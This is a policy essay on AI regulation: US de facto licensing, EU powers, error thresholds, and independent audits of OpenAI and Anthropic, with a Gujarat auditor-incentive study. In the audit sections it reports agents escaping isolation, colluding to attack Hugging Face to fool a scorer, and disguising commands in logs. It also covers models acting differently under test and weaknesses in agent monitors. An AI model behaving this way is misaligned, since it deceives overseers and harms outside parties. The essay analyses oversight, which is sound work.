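In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. Ball co-wrote the earlier proposal to regulate companies instead of models, and helped write the administration's AI strategy while he was a White House adviser. He had a personal stake in the question because he was about to join OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced the move on 18 June, about a week before he wrote the essay, and he started on 6 July. The essay states that it does not give OpenAI's views.

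His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials making the decisions, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected officials to keep refusing general release until they had a safety standard they trusted, and he doubted they had the staff to write a good one. But he called the government's security concerns serious and blamed people in and around the administration who had played them down the year before.

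A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted." That describes the order correctly, but a developer that had just watched the government take a rival's model off the market for 18 days would find it hard to treat a request as optional. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, had warned before either case that the voluntary arrangements could become expected practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still called the system de facto licensing in October.

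Ball was too pessimistic about refusals. Both models reached the public by 9 July, weeks before the government finished its framework. The secrecy lasted much longer. In August the White House said the framework was complete but would not reveal its contents or which companies had seen it, The Next Web reported. The tests and the threshold for coverage are both classified. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies invited to take part would learn the details.

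The government has good reason to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them and a hacker could learn from them. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, since the government could publish the deadlines, the kinds of evidence it wants, the grounds for refusal and the route of appeal without revealing any test questions.

Without those rules, a developer may also wonder whether politics affected its case. In July a senior official and an adviser publicly attacked Ball's views on regulation. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), this could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the government. There is no sign that the quarrel delayed a model, but if it had, OpenAI would have had no published criteria to cite.

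Ball also stressed the cost of waiting. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $10 billion in its first six months, spread evenly, an 18-day delay would cost the developer about $1 billion in sales. The $2 billion false stop in the earlier example equals a delay of about five weeks. Society may lose less than the developer, because some customers will use a rival's model instead, or more, if hospitals and security teams have no good substitute.

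He added that developers improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, so a long wait can postpone some safety work too. That argument is good for faults that show up in ordinary use and cause little harm, but much weaker for a model that can break out of its test environment, since the harm may come before the company learns anything useful.

Anthropic had just lost its newest product for almost three weeks, but it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for a process set out in statute, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts. Clear rules let a developer plan ahead, even when they are demanding.

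### Why the EU's powers are not a licence

The EU has written much of that process into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, seek access to a model's source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sale of the model, or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

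A developer does not need approval before using or selling these models. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But training continues unless someone intervenes, and the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission to reply.

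This arrangement should cause fewer false stops than a licence would. It will also miss dangers that appear and cause harm before an investigation finishes. The Commission opened formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had escaped, which is about as early as a regulator in such a system can act when nobody has warned it. Its strongest sanction is the loss of the European market, which has little effect on a developer that is still training a model in the United States and has nothing to sell yet.

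The American order against Fable 5 had a similar effect to an EU market withdrawal, but it came without a published evaluation or a stated standard. Europe's process is more predictable and will probably be slower. A government that expects emergencies also needs a power to act quickly, and it can limit the damage from mistakes by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless officials justify them.

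### What Congress might require

Several members of Congress want the government to review models before release, but none of their plans is law. Representative Jayapal's charter plan goes furthest. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework for advanced models in 2023. According to Amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer was pressing in September 2026 for mandatory government review of the most advanced models and had said that outside audits alone were not enough.

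The FRONTIER Act would instead have the Commerce Department license private auditors to assess the largest developers, while developers would still need no permission to train. The assessment would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Developers could ask for an administrative review of an emergency suspension order, but courts would have only limited power over a provisional one.

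Under Gottheimer's approach, a government reviewer could refuse a dangerous model directly. This would save time if the reviewer were competent, but the federal testing centre lacks the kind of staff the approach would depend on. Giving the centre a legal veto without a larger budget would probably produce long queues or hurried approvals.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction. Bills from the present Congress lapse when it ends, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes first. On 3 December, companies that had signed the voluntary White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according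 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### How strict should a reviewer be?

Any reviewer with a veto has to choose how much doubt to tolerate. Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades, with better data than AI regulators have. Based on a trial's results, they may approve a useless drug or reject one that works. Demanding stronger evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, unless the trial also enrols more patients. By convention, American regulators usually accept a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial.

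Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether one figure makes sense for every disease. They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to assign a cost to two mistakes: approving a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting a good one, which leaves them with the disease. They then searched for the trial design and evidence threshold that together gave the lowest expected cost.

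For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold gave a useless drug a 23.9 to 27.8 percent chance of approval, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which tends to be less deadly, the best threshold was stricter than usual, at 1.2 to 1.5 percent. Patients who will soon die without treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails, but a great deal if regulators reject one that works.

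The same reasoning can set a threshold for training runs, although the severity of the harm now pushes towards caution. With H as the harm from a missed danger and D as the cost of a false stop, an agency minimises expected cost by stopping a run whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds

D ÷ (D + H)

If a false stop costs $2 billion and a missed danger costs $100 billion, the agency should stop any run with more than about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If a missed danger costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

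Suppose also that the agency has a test on which safe runs score 0 on average and dangerous runs score 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agency stops every run that scores above a cut-off. If 5 percent of runs are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the cut-offs that minimize the total cost of errors give the following error rates.

| Harm per missed danger (invented) | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs missed |
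|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | 37% |
| $38 billion | 16% | 16% |
| $100 billion | 30% | 7% |

In the last row, a false-stop rate of 30 percent is the right choice given how poor the test is, even though it sounds like bad administration. A better test would reduce both errors. Critics who judge an agency by how many safe runs it delays therefore need to know what harm it is trying to prevent and how well anyone could tell safe runs from dangerous ones.

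AI training lacks nearly everything that made the drug calculation possible. In a drug trial, researchers give the treatment to randomly chosen patients, withhold it from others and count the deaths. Training runs have no comparable trial, and too few have gone badly to show how dangerous ones score on tests. A developer can also retrain a model or give it new tools after approval, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. A model might even behave better during a test because it detects that it is being tested.

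The costs are also harder to estimate. Isakov and his colleagues could draw on national disease statistics, but nobody has such figures for a disaster that has never happened. Also, unlike patients in a trial, most of the people at risk from a training run haven't agreed to it.

An agency could still publish how many safe runs it is willing to delay to stop one dangerous run. The number would rest on judgement, but legislators could dispute it, and developers could see whether the agency treated them alike. Publishing it would also discourage officials from changing their standard after every scandal or industry complaint.

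### Would licensing just move the danger?

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, doubts that any agency could control training. He thinks governments can enforce rules on how people use AI, but he argues that rules on developing more capable models would fail. His reasons are that governments can't verify what others are training, countries will break agreements that weaken them, and the benefits of AI are so broad that voters won't support restraint for long.

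Koonin explains the first reason by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes special materials and large plants, which international inspectors can detect with satellites and air samples. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA to order can at least screen for dangerous sequences. He thinks AI training leaves no such trace. The chips are on sale, much of the knowledge is public, and an outsider couldn't tell training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from running a weather forecast.

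That example suits small models but not the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the American threshold. A covered run is much larger. If each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the site would need 42 megawatts, roughly the average use of 35,000 American homes. As Smith notes, frontier training needs thousands of leading chips in large clusters, and many developers rent theirs from a few cloud companies that could report their customers.

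A domestic agency can also inspect developers from the inside. It can read their logs, interview their staff and require them to register large clusters. Koonin accepts that the government could make American developers keep detailed records of tests and incidents and show them to officials in confidence. He also sees merit in examiners who can demand fixes, as bank examiners do. But he objects to presenting these measures as control over AI development worldwide.

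He is right that counting chips won't show what they are computing, and developers may learn to train dangerous models with far fewer operations. Chips can also go missing. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. A licensing requirement for large runs would not catch anyone who built a cluster from such chips in a country that didn't enforce it.

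Koonin's other practical objection is that an AI company could escape supervision by moving abroad or publishing its weights. Banks, by contrast, accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Moving abroad may be harder than he suggests, since the company would need a new supply of chips and power and many of its engineers might refuse to go, but it would matter even if only some developers left.

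In the earlier cost example, licensing missed 30 percent of dangerous runs and the break-even harm was about $37 billion. If a fifth of the dangerous runs move to a country whose checks miss 80 percent of such runs, the overall share missed rises to 40 percent and the break-even harm rises to about $56 billion, assuming other costs stay the same. If half of them move, the share missed rises to 55 percent and the break-even harm to about $223 billion.

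A developer that moved its training abroad would probably still want American customers, so Congress could require a licence to sell a model in the United States, wherever it was trained. That would remove much of the incentive to leave, but it would not affect a company that kept its model for its own use or a foreign government that never meant to sell one.

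## What an independent auditor can see and establish

A third-party audit avoids the queues of a licensing system, because the developer can keep working while an outsider checks what it has said and done. But an audit can reduce danger only if the auditor sees enough to find faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information isn't enough for this. It calls for auditors to have deep but secure access to confidential material, so that they can verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against standards.

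Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more auditing. They nevertheless acknowledged that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can influence what an assessor examines, when, and what it publishes. Later in 2026, the parties to several of these contracts disclosed some of the terms, which makes it possible to compare what the assessors could see.

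### From scope to follow-up

The investigation of July's Hugging Face breach was narrower than a full audit but followed most of the same steps. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent OpenAI two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

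The parties first agree on a scope. OpenAI limited this investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The team could therefore say a good deal about what the agents had done, but it could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the evidence against, such as a law, an industry code or the developer's own safety framework. The August team had no such standard, just seven questions to answer, so it could report facts but could not pass or fail the company.

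A developer can also give auditors access to documents, logs, models and staff. For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read it, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. OpenAI gave the August team about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. For a thorough investigation, METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

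The team then tests and analyses the evidence it has. Three people could not read over a thousand very long transcripts, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They still added a lot to the public account, reporting that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

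An auditor can use a draft report to ask for more data and time, as well as to let the company correct errors. The August team had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In its first draft, the team raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited it back for two more days. In the second draft, the team pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set and allowed another two days. The investigators learned only on that last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after two days, they would probably have got this wrong.

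OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had contained more than 100. The investigators kept the right to tell readers whether anything important to their conclusions was missing, and said that nothing was, apart from exceptions noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators stood by their conclusions but admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redaction. Any auditor who needs the company's invitation to come back will feel the same pressure.

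Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days if the developer alters the model. Follow-up would combine regular reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of the rest.

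### Did the developer keep its rules, and are they good enough?

In the earlier example, a checkpoint completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold is 50 percent. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test when it had promised to, recorded the result honestly and did what the framework required. In an adequacy audit, the auditor judges whether 50 percent is a sensible threshold and whether the testers gave the model good enough tools.

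A developer can pass one of these audits and fail the other. A company that promises little and keeps its promises will pass a compliance audit every year, while a company that skips one test promised in its strict framework will fail, even though it may be safer.

From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly audit of large frontier developers. It is essentially a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework. This should make broken promises harder to hide, which matters in any state that relies on developers' own frameworks. But the auditor has no obvious basis for failing a developer whose framework is weak, and developers who expect an audit have one more reason to write rules that are easy to satisfy.

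METR's work for Anthropic is an example of an adequacy review. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with a section on the danger that they might automate AI research. METR (2026) assessed the quality of that section's argument about catastrophic risk, which a compliance audit would not have done. It then prepared an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, published both versions, and promised another if the final changes materially affected its opinion. Each version has an appendix explaining how METR carried out the review and how the two versions differ.

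Unlike a compliance auditor, which can point to what the developer wrote, an adequacy auditor often has no agreed standard and has to rely on its own opinion of how much risk is acceptable. Two good auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Leaving such a large question to an unelected private body is also odd, although without an adequacy audit the developer answers it alone.

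The two audits do different work, as the earlier invented example of a developer's safety process shows. The first row gives its original figures.

| Effect of the audit (invented) | Covered by thresholds | Detected by tests | Acted on by managers | Dangerous models not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 90% | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| Compliance audit makes managers act on every detection | 90% | 80% | 100% | 28% |
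| Adequacy audit improves thresholds and tests | 95% | 90% | 80% | 32% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 100% | 14% |

These assumptions about what an audit achieves are generous. Still, a law that requires only one kind of audit misses much of the possible benefit.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit would know how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

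| Level | What the auditor needs | What the auditor can then claim | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | A particular system had certain properties when the auditor examined it | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's word | The company as a whole handles its main risks in a certain way | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
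| AAL-3 | Direct checks on most of what the company says, across its systems and decisions | High confidence about the whole company, though a skilled deception might still succeed | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The top level is hard to reach because a dishonest company has many ways to cheat. It could edit its logs, give the auditor a different model from the one its staff use, or train another model on chips it never disclosed. To rule out all of this, an auditor would need evidence that the company couldn't alter, and much of the technology for collecting such evidence doesn't exist yet.

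Even if the company is honest, an auditor cannot rule out rare misbehaviour by reading a sample of agent sessions. If a fraction p of sessions contain serious misbehaviour and the auditor reads n sessions at random, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. If one session in 1,000 is bad, an auditor who reads 300 has only a 26 percent chance of finding a bad one, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

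The same formula can be used to interpret a clean result. If an auditor read 1,300 random sessions and found no misbehaviour, the true rate could easily be as high as 0.23 percent. For a developer running a million sessions a month, that would mean 2,300 bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises misbehaviour on sight and that nobody at the company chose the sessions. Without random selection, a clean result is very little evidence about the sessions the auditor didn't read.

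### The engagements of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its first embedded team in October. OpenAI announced four organisations in November: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which examines how developers test their models; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

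The terms below come from Wijk and colleagues, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and two posts in the newsletter thezvi. "Not given" means the term does not appear in these sources.

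| Engagement | Staff | Duration | Access | Choice of interviewees | What the company can redact | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach investigation at OpenAI (August) | 3 | 6 days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Not given | Any non-public information | Yes, after redaction |
| METR's study of Anthropic's pace (November) | Not given | About 11 weeks | Internal data on research, computing and unreleased models | About 15 key staff, on topics set in advance | Any non-public information | Overall conclusions freely; evidence after redaction |
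| METR's embedded team at Anthropic (October) | 6 | Not given | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model design | Yes, without prior approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November) | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves them; Apollo can ask for others | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
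| METR at OpenAI (November) | Not given | Not given | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI (November) | Not given | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned for 2027 | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their behaviour | OpenAI approves them | Confidential information | Yes, except results on models used only internally |
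| Goodfire at OpenAI (November) | Not given | Not given | Models' internal workings during training | Not given | Confidential information | Yes, as the work goes on |

Anthropic's October terms are the strongest in the table. The METR team embedded at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Groups in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

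Apollo's terms at OpenAI show how rules about conversations with employees can limit what an auditor learns and publishes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. And if the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage employees from sharing information that embarrasses the company.

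Apollo has chosen well what to test. It will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions: that OpenAI's training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models did not attempt it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if an attempt would have been visible.

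A narrow engagement can also establish that a particular safeguard has weaknesses, though it cannot judge a whole company. In October, according to METR's list of its work, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

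As thezvi pointed out, none of OpenAI's four November engagements checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will ask that question in 2028, and OpenAI could complete all four engagements successfully without learning whether it would pass.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November report tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The size of that speedup matters for every form of oversight, because a developer that improves its models twice as fast leaves everyone else half as much time to check them.

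METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers were far from certain of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not. They saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detail.

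METR published an estimate that scores on a set of capability tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public can check only part of this estimate, because the index behind it is Anthropic's own and the faster growth is clearest when the scores of models that Anthropic has not released are included. METR also used interviews and surveys. In informal polls, employees who used the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, something else must have been limiting the company's progress, which was only about twice as fast. They may instead have overestimated how much the model helped.

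Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could tell readers which findings depended on hidden evidence, but readers cannot examine that evidence or judge whether they agree with METR's interpretation. This is a loss because METR's team disagreed about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

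Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, worsening the danger that worried METR. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is only modest evidence that METR was right, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

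McCandlish's argument is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator or a second auditor, who could read the full report of about 100 pages in confidence and say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Nothing required Anthropic to allow such a review, and thezvi suggested that Congress use a subpoena.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators had said in advance what terms they thought necessary. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared with more than 100 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter set five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

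- The evaluator is independent, controls what it writes, and has no other significant business with the developer.
- The developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access after limited redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
- The developer can't retaliate over an unflattering finding, and the evaluator's funding would survive one.
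- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes close to meeting the conditions on publication and access. Anthropic does less well on variety, because only one organisation has that level of access. METR's November study of Anthropic's pace, done under an earlier agreement, would fail the publication condition, since the letter allows redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests.

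OpenAI does better on variety, with four organisations working on different problems. Goodfire meets the independence condition least well. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. The newsletter also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but that doesn't make it an independent check on the company.

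Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, his organisation accepted much less access to OpenAI than an employee has. That was probably sensible, since refusing might have left the work undone. It also suggests that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the developer can choose another one.

### The dispute over access at OpenAI

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics said the November terms broke this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. METR had proposed a broad survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote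 that it had agreed to something narrower.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on the approved list, and the company had a process for confirming things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro, the access also covers source code and monitoring systems when they are needed for an assessment.

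OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and the access it has granted is worth having. But the company chose the phrase "employee-like", and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could offer access much closer to that description. Mother Jones, one of the harsher critics, disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The main facts in its article also appear in OpenAI's and Apollo's own statements, so the criticism does not depend on the magazine's good faith.

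The argument became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact at the company. The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that the three had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three said afterwards that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access, and no colleague could explain to him why they had to.

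The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. An employee helping an evaluator can mishandle confidential material, but a company can also use confidentiality rules to remove someone who helps too much. Either way, the remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. In its letter, the Forum asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't ask them to protect employees who talk to evaluators. That looks like a mistake because, as Von Arx points out, employees can tell an evaluator in interviews what it has missed.

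### People, evidence and the power to stop

METR took part in four of the seven engagements in the table. In the same few months it also reviewed parts of Anthropic's latest risk report and tested new models before release. No other evaluator had nearly as broad access, so any blind spot METR has may affect what the public knows about both companies.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's access brings. Putting six people into each of the five to ten American frontier developers would take 30 to 60 evaluators, all with skills for which the developers themselves pay very well, and by Krell's standard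 each team would still be only a pilot.

Even with more staff, an auditor would still depend on the company for evidence. OpenAI decided which dates the August team could examine and assembled the transcripts the team read. Agents had also successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. These disguises were all small in scale, but an auditor who relies on logs now has to ask whether the company has been honest and whether its models have tampered with the logs. In October METR urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any critical security system.

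Developers have a fair reason to limit what auditors can take away. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to several frontier developers would be a much more attractive target. That is an argument for having auditors work on the company's premises and machines, as the team at Anthropic does.

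An auditor also can't stop a run, even when the findings are serious and the developer accepts them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, read her colleagues' November report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic was free to keep training in the meantime, while McCandlish said it would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

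## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on developers for its income has even more reason to be lenient than the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had, because an unhappy client can hire someone else the next year. Even an honest auditor may respond by giving the client the benefit of each doubt.

A small formula shows what an honest auditor is up against. Let V be the future profit an auditor expects from a client, and q the extra chance of losing that client after an unfavourable report. Let b be the chance that somebody later exposes a false clean report, and L what the auditor would then lose. Looking only at money, honesty pays when

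b × L > q × V

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor makes $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for six years, so the contract's value, V, is $30 million. If a damning report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $12 million on average. If a false report has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the auditor must stand to lose more than $120 million for honesty to be more profitable, and few audit organisations are worth that much.

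Possible remedies also follow from the formula. Having someone other than the client choose the auditor brings q close to zero, checking the auditor's work raises b, and punishing bad work more heavily raises L. In India, researchers tried most of these remedies at once and measured the results.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and one of its most polluted. Since 1996 its High Court has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could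 lose its certificate.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system still worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement and barely read them.

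The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The other half carried on as before. For two years, the reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900 or so, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
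- Technical staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

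| Auditors' readings compared with repeat checks | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust: auditors' readings just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust: repeat readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while repeat checks found that 59 percent did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but didn't end them, as the 39 percent in the first row shows.

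In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

Pollution then fell at the factories under the new audit system. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between readings). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings at factories under the old system raise the estimate. Capping them lowers it to 0.14 or 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

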